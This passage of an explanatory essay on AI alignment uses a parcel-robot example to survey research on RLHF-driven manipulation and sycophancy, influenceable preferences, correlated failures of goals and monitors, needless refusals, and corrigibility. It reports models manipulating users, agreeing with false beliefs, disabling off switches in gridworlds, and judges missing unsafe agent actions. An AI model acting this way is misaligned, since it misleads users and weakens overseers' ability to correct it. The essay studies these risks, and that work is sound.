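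The researchers also tried adding ordinary safety training and having a second model filter out bad conversations. Both helped in some settings, but sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation instead. The researchers had chosen settings where they expected trouble, and they used other language models to play the users. The results show that the training under study can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so with real people.

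*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million real conversations with the AI assistant Claude. It looked for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that weren't really their own. The most common severe kind involved false beliefs and appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a higher share of positive ratings than average.

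Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. They were well below average when users had acted against their own values, often because those users said they regretted it. People don't complain about a harm they haven't noticed, as with the vase that the robot glued back together.

Sharma and colleagues used a model trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best of up to 32 replies. The share of disempowering replies hardly changed, which is better than the raw user ratings would suggest. Training the scorer carefully may therefore remove much of the reward for disempowering replies, but it didn't produce a clear penalty for them. The ratings covered whole conversations, though, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

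Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Their result can be written as

new share of agreeing replies = p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

where p is the share of agreeing replies before training. The values m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(β × reward) over the replies that agree and the replies that correct the user, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose 20% of replies agree at first, and every agreeing reply earns 1 point more than every correction. Agreement rises to about 40% if β is 1 and to 83% if β is 3. If corrections earn the extra point instead, it falls to about 8% when β is 1. A small bias in people's ratings can therefore become a large one in the model's behaviour.

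Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on prompts that contained a user's mistake. For roughly 30–40% of these prompts, replies that agreed with the mistake earned a higher reward on average than replies that corrected it. Selecting replies more strongly by reward raised agreement on those prompts and lowered it on the others. They propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, just large enough to cancel this bias. This treats manipulation as another side effect. But the penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model trained against an unreliable one may learn to exploit its errors.

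In all three studies, people's approval was most or all of the goal, as in full value learning. None trained an agent that had a fixed task and asked people only for permission. Such an agent would have less to gain from approval, but the same bias could affect it. If owners keep saying yes because nobody has told them about the wheels, a predictor trained on their answers will learn that wet wheels on a rug are fine.

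### When people really change their minds

In the cases so far, the robot hides or distorts the owner's real opinion. But the robot could also change that opinion. After years of hearing the robot say that rugs are there to be walked on, the owner might really stop minding stains. The owner would then be honest in saying that a stain is fine, but the robot would have caused that answer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem by letting the person's reward function change along with the rest of the world.

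In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first time, he hates it and the AI loses 100 points. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives the AI 100 points each time it shows him more. From the third time onwards, the AI is ahead. The original Bob would never want to see such material and the converted Bob always would, so no single policy is best for both.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The table shows six of them.

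| Whose opinion counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | The AI converts him, because his later approval outweighs his first objection |
| Bob's at the end | The AI is even freer to convert him, because his earlier objections don't count |
| Bob's at the start | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one |
| Bob's as it would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help him develop any better than that |
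| Bob's right now, ignoring the future | The AI may still use influence that pays immediately, such as clickbait |
| Every opinion Bob could come to hold | The AI does nothing, because no other plan satisfies them all |

One of the other two has the designer choose the correct version of Bob's preferences, which requires the moral judgement that the designer was trying to avoid. The other forbids the AI to change how those preferences develop, which often leaves it with little to do. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight risks either unwanted influence or excessive caution.

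Their framework also covers a learned penalty, since the penalty is part of how a person evaluates what the AI does. But caution sacrifices much less when the task is fixed. The rule in the last row requires a plan to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every opinion the person could come to hold. Whether the owner hates stains or has stopped minding them, they prefer a delivery by the long way to no delivery, so the robot can go round the rug and loses only 4 points. Bob's AI, by contrast, has to do nothing because the two versions of Bob disagree about its whole purpose.

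### Making influence worthless

The simplest remedy, suggested by Amodei and colleagues, is to freeze what the robot has learned before it starts work. Steering then loses the robot a point and changes nothing, so it scores 5 instead of 6 and has no reason to steer. Carroll and colleagues warn that updating the frozen answers when they go out of date may not help, because a person whom the AI has already influenced may confirm the new opinion.

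Frozen goals can also do more harm than frozen prohibitions. Carroll and colleagues borrow the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life. An AI that pursues his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes. An outdated ban on crossing the rug only slows the robot's deliveries, because it gives the robot nothing to push for.

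The robot could also treat answers as evidence about what the owner already wanted. If steering would get a yes whether or not the owner minds stains, the yes is not evidence, and the rug stays locked. This makes the learning uninfluenceable as long as preferences don't change, but the robot needs a good model of how its behaviour affects what people say. If it assumes people always mean what they say, it will believe a yes even from an owner rushing for a train.

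Armstrong and colleagues describe a remedy that works for any learning process. Suppose an agent is told to maximise the reward that somebody will write down and put in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can simply write its own. If the agent must instead maximise the reward that person *would have* written had it never been switched on, tampering with the envelope achieves nothing. For the rug, somebody has to work out what the owner would have said if there were no robot, and the owner can't correct the result along the way. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so a designer who wants the owner to be able to correct the robot has to accept some risk that the robot will influence the corrections.

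*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) changes what counts as a gain. In its example, a person blocks the short way to an ice cream. The agent earns 1 point by going the long way, or 10 by pushing the person into a river and taking the short way. The paper's objective scores the short way as if the person were still standing there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. Similarly, the parcel robot would score a trip over the rug as if it had never steered the owner. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent may take the short way, so it can respond to changes that an agent with frozen answers would miss.

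Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals are versions of this idea, including frozen preferences, the envelope remedy and decoupled approval, in which the agent gets feedback about a different action from the one it took. All of them need an estimate of what would have happened without the influence. Over more than one step, experiments generally can't provide that estimate without further assumptions.

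These methods also remove only the incentive to influence people, and influence can happen by accident. In a simulated recommendation system, the new objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Similarly, a robot that leaves a little mud on the floor every day might get its owner used to mud.

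Short-horizon approval is another option. Suppose that changing the owner's whole attitude to rugs loses the robot 10 points but saves it 4 on every later delivery. The robot has a net gain only from the third delivery, so it won't try this if it looks only two deliveries ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of cases, influence that leads to a higher average reward always becomes worthwhile over a long enough period. But a short horizon doesn't prevent steering that brings an immediate gain, like the 1-point steering in the first example. It can even encourage influence that backfires later. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today but loses the user's trust over the following months.

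If people judged each action separately, before its results arrived, the robot would no longer be rewarded for steering in order to use the rug later. But it would depend on a person to recognise which steps are worth taking, so it would be less useful wherever it could plan better than that person. The loss is smaller if people's approval settles only which side effects are acceptable, because the robot can still plan the delivery itself. If approval has to supply the whole goal, the robot can plan no further ahead than the people who approve its actions.

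## If some values must be learned anyway, why not learn them all?

An agent that asks people only about side effects still has to learn something about what they value. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, argued in an online discussion that this could make the approach redundant. Because tiny effects spread, switching on any computer that does something important eventually changes even which children are born. To ignore such changes, an impact measure would need a description of the world very close to the one people use to judge outcomes. Filan suspected that getting this description would take about as much human input as value learning, and that afterwards "one could just do value learning" and drop the impact measure. Filan called this more of an impression than a belief.

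Describing the world doesn't determine the owner's values. Someone who has picked out the vase, the rug and the door as the features to track in the parcel home still has to learn which of the 40,320 rankings is the owner's. But picking out the features may take more information than judging them. Suppose ten features out of 1,000 candidates matter to the owner. Either learner needs about 78 bits to identify those ten. The side-effect learner then needs 10 more bits for its signs, or 88 in total, and the value learner needs up to 77 more for its weights, or roughly 155 in total. With the features supplied, the side-effect learner needed about an eighth as much information as the value learner. When both must also identify the features, it needs more than half as much, so Filan is right about a large part of the information required.

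Krakovna hopes that an agent could find most of these features without asking anyone. The description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference people care about, so it might separate red vases from green ones but ignore air molecules. A household robot may form such concepts while it learns its ordinary jobs. This seems likely for vases but less likely for the salts in Armstrong's bucket, which few household jobs would teach a robot to notice.

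Vaniver, another participant in the discussion, objected to the way the middle route divides the problem, because splitting a problem in two helps only if neither part depends on the other. Vaniver thought a complete solution would probably include something like an impact measure, but doubted that working on it separately made the rest easier. When someone asked why getting the penalty right wouldn't be enough, Vaniver replied that an AI whose goal greatly overvalues some option will still choose it despite a large, correctly estimated penalty.

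For example, suppose the parcel robot correctly estimates the harm to the owner from a broken vase at 70 points, but its learned goal wrongly values saving ten seconds at 100. The robot breaks the vase for an expected net gain of 30 points. This happens only because the penalty is finite and the error in the goal is larger. If the owner has locked the vase, no reward justifies breaking it. A 70-point penalty is also enough if the robot keeps its original proxy reward, which never gives more than 10 points for a delivery. The two parts can therefore be fairly independent if the task reward is small and bounded, but not if the agent pursues an ambitious learned goal.

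Krakovna suggests that keeping the parts separate may also make the result easier for people to interpret, which would be a reason to do it even if it saves no learning. An owner can check a list like "vase locked, rug locked, door free" for mistakes in a few seconds. Finding the same mistake in one learned score for the whole home would be much harder.

Whether the middle route is worthwhile depends on whether the AI must be safe for ordinary goals or must only avoid catastrophes, the lower standard Wei Dai describes. Dai thinks researchers often don't make clear which they want. He thinks the lower standard is enough only for work that reduces the risk of a much larger disaster, where people might accept some lesser harm.

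### When the goal and the safeguard fail together

One reason to have a separate safeguard is that the learned goal may be wrong. Turner once argued that impact measures are useful to the extent that we expect value alignment to fail. He wanted to avoid "shared points of failure", since a measure that relies heavily on value learning is likely to fail with it.

Suppose the learned goal has a 20% chance of being dangerously wrong, and the safeguard meant to stop the damage has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both happen 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the time. If the safeguard fails only when the goal is wrong, both happen 10% of the time.

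Most cases are somewhere in between. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which discusses protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, separates out causes that defeat two barriers at once. In its terms,

chance that both fail = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

where q_cc is the chance of a shared cause, and q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each barrier fails when there isn't one. The table applies this to the example, keeping the overall failure rates at 20% and 10%.

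| Chance of a shared cause | Chance that both fail | Share of bad goals the safeguard stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 90% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 86% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 71% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |

Even in the bottom row, the safeguard halves the risk because it is more reliable than the goal. If it also failed 20% of the time, and always together with the goal, it would be worthless. A safeguard that is easier to learn can therefore be useful without being independent. Halving the number of accidents is a good result for everyday deliveries, but a 10% or even 2% chance of a catastrophe is far too high, so a safeguard meant to prevent one needs to be much more independent.

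A penalty calculated from the learned goal can miss errors in that goal. Suppose the goal gives a home with an intact vase 90 points, and wrongly gives the same home with a broken vase 95 points instead of 20. The robot would then raise its score by breaking the vase, and a penalty that counts only losses in that score would be zero. A single yes-or-no answer from the owner about whether breaking the vase matters, stored separately, would have prevented this.

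Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how much seven existing alignment methods share weaknesses. They considered seven conditions under which a method might fail, such as an AI pretending to be aligned during training. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one shared five of the seven weaknesses. Debate between AIs, judged by a person, and editing a model's internal representations made a much better combination. The only weakness those two clearly shared was that a system might generalise dangerously from its training, a weakness that affected six of the seven methods.

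These are judgements about how the methods work, not measured failure rates, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They didn't assess side-effect penalties, but a penalty trained on people's ratings would resemble their first group and would probably have most of the same weaknesses as a goal trained that way.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards fail together by testing fixed rules and language model judges on 560 actions that an AI agent should not be allowed to take. Two judges each missed 10.5% of these actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their mistakes were independent. The fixed rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one judge both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their mistakes were independent.

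This supports Turner's preference for a safeguard that works differently from the learned goal, such as a value-agnostic measure or a list of locked features. But a different mechanism doesn't make a safeguard effective. The default rules missed 52.9% of the actions in a domain they didn't target. Adding rules for cloud computing made the rule set more accurate, but it still caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. Yang also didn't test the safeguards against an adversary that adapts to them. An agent that searches hard for high-scoring plans may find the few that get past both.

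### Sharing people, data and models

An obvious remedy is to use a different model for the safeguard, since copies of the same model tend to repeat one another's mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents using one model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. However, *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that combining them removes independent errors but not the ones they inherit from a common base model.

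Buying the second model from another company helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. Using better models may therefore make the goal and the safeguard more reliable but less independent of each other.

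The people who supply the answers can also be a shared cause of error. In a 1986 experiment described in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 27 programmers wrote versions of the same program without talking to one another. Their versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to similar training and the same difficult parts of the problem. An ambiguous specification can also mislead everyone who works from it. A household robot's specification comes partly from what its owner says. An owner who hasn't noticed that the vase is glued together will give the same misleading evidence to a value learner and a side-effect learner, whatever models they use.

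Designers can reduce this overlap by asking different people, or by telling them about damage before asking for their judgment. They can also train one system on ratings of results and the other on answers to direct questions about particular changes. None of this guarantees independence, but *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* cites later work showing that several versions can improve reliability even when they aren't independent.

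Krakovna warns that a safeguard can also create a false sense of security. For example, a safeguard might fail 10% of the time. If designers trust it and let the goal's failure rate rise from 20% to 40%, the chance that both the goal and the safeguard fail doubles from 2% to 4%, even if their failures are independent.

### Which mistakes cost more

The second reply is that a safeguard can make its mistakes in the less harmful direction. Suppose two robots each judge 100 objects and get ten wrong, so both are 90% accurate. The first needlessly avoids ten harmless objects and loses 1 point for each detour, or 10 points in total. The second treats ten treasured vases as free to break, which could lose the owner 700 points.

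A robot that knows these losses can compare the expected loss from damaging an object with the loss from taking care, as it did when it expected a second instruction after the delivery. It doesn't have to decide whether the owner probably cares about the object. If a vase is worth 70 points and a detour loses 1, the robot should avoid the vase when there is more than about a 1.4% chance that the owner cares about it. A value learner could be equally cautious by giving a low score to anything it is unsure about, but that would add something very like a side-effect penalty to its goal.

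This reply seems best suited to preventing catastrophes, where the possible loss is enormous and the loss from a needless refusal usually isn't. But the larger the possible loss, the more evidence the agent needs before it can act. Roughly 3/p trials without harm give 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below p, so getting below 1.4% takes about 210 trials. If the harm were a million times as bad as the loss from avoiding it, the rate would have to be below one in a million. Showing that would take about three million trials, unless the agent could rule out the harm another way, such as by understanding what causes it.

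Needless prohibitions also add up. If an agent wrongly forbids 5% of harmless changes, and these mistakes are independent, it can do 95% of tasks that require one change, 36% of those that require 20, and fewer than 1% of those that require 100. Adding safeguards makes this worse because, as Yang points out, damage gets through only if every layer misses it, but any one layer can raise a false alarm. A very cautious agent may therefore be fine for a small task, or for one important project that people have time to check. In general use, it would often refuse to work, which would tempt designers to weaken the safeguard. Dung and Mai call this kind of drawback a safety tax, and note that a high one gives developers a reason to proceed unsafely.

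In everyday use, the two kinds of error are also closer in severity. If the robot closes a door that the owner wanted open, the owner loses 5 points and the robot loses another half point for the time it takes. That is still less than the 20 points lost for a dirty rug, but a robot that makes such mistakes on every trip soon does more harm than one stain would.

An error in a safeguard can do more than forbid harmless actions. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, objected that a slightly wrong impact penalty could make a good goal worse. For example, the agent that took sushi away from a hungry customer had a penalty that gave it a reason to interfere. Krakovna adds that a more capable agent with this incentive might take control of its surroundings to stop people from using up options. Locked features avoid this problem because they restrict only what the robot itself may change, so the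 robot has no reason to intervene if its owner wants to break the vase.

### Keeping the goal correctable

An agent may not need the right goal immediately if people can correct it later. Krakovna and colleagues suggested that preserving an agent's ability to pursue the right goal might be easier than making sure it learns that goal. They hoped this could lead to the minimalistic value alignment Krakovna has described. The theorem about goals revealed later supports keeping options open, but it assumes the agent can't affect the reveal.

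Experiments show why that assumption matters. In one gridworld, an agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents penalized only for losing options disabled the switch, while agents also penalized for gaining options left it alone. Disabling the switch takes no options away from the agent, so a loss-only penalty doesn't discourage it. But penalizing gains can also discourage improvements that people want.

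Designers could address correction directly instead of relying on an impact measure to protect it. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to turn nearly any goal into a version that accepts updates, without making the agent perform worse. The method uses predictions of the reward the agent would earn if it could prevent an update without giving anything up. The agent receives that amount when it accepts the update, so it gains nothing by resisting. If this works in practice, designers can separate correctability from the rest of the goal, which is the kind of division Vaniver was looking for.

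But accepting updates is only part of staying correctable. The essay *Corrigibility* uses the term more broadly, for an AI that helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in effective control. *The limits of corrigibility* argues that, outside a few simple examples, being corrigible in this strong sense requires working out human values, especially when an AI makes powerful, long-term decisions. For instance, an AI can't report every effect of a large plan, so it has to judge which ones people would want to know about, whereas it can obey an off switch without making that kind of judgement.

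The limited version may be enough for everyday use. If a robot's mistaken permission leads it to break one ornament a week, an owner who notices the first breakage and corrects the robot loses one ornament that year instead of 52. This only works if the owner notices the damage and can tolerate it happening once.

An off switch can help prevent catastrophes only if the agent also avoids anything that would end people's ability to correct it, such as killing them or disabling the switch. These prohibitions cover far less than everything people value, so they are probably the best case for learning only some values. But they meet only the lower standard of preventing catastrophes, since they would still let the agent ruin every rug in the house.

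They may also miss a slower kind of disaster. Christiano worried that increasingly powerful AI could make the world change so fast and become so complicated that people gradually lose any idea of how to steer it. They might keep relying on AI because they don't think others will give them time to stop. This could happen even if every off switch still worked and no single change was large or unwelcome. To help, an AI would have to know which choices people still understand and which they would want to keep making themselves.
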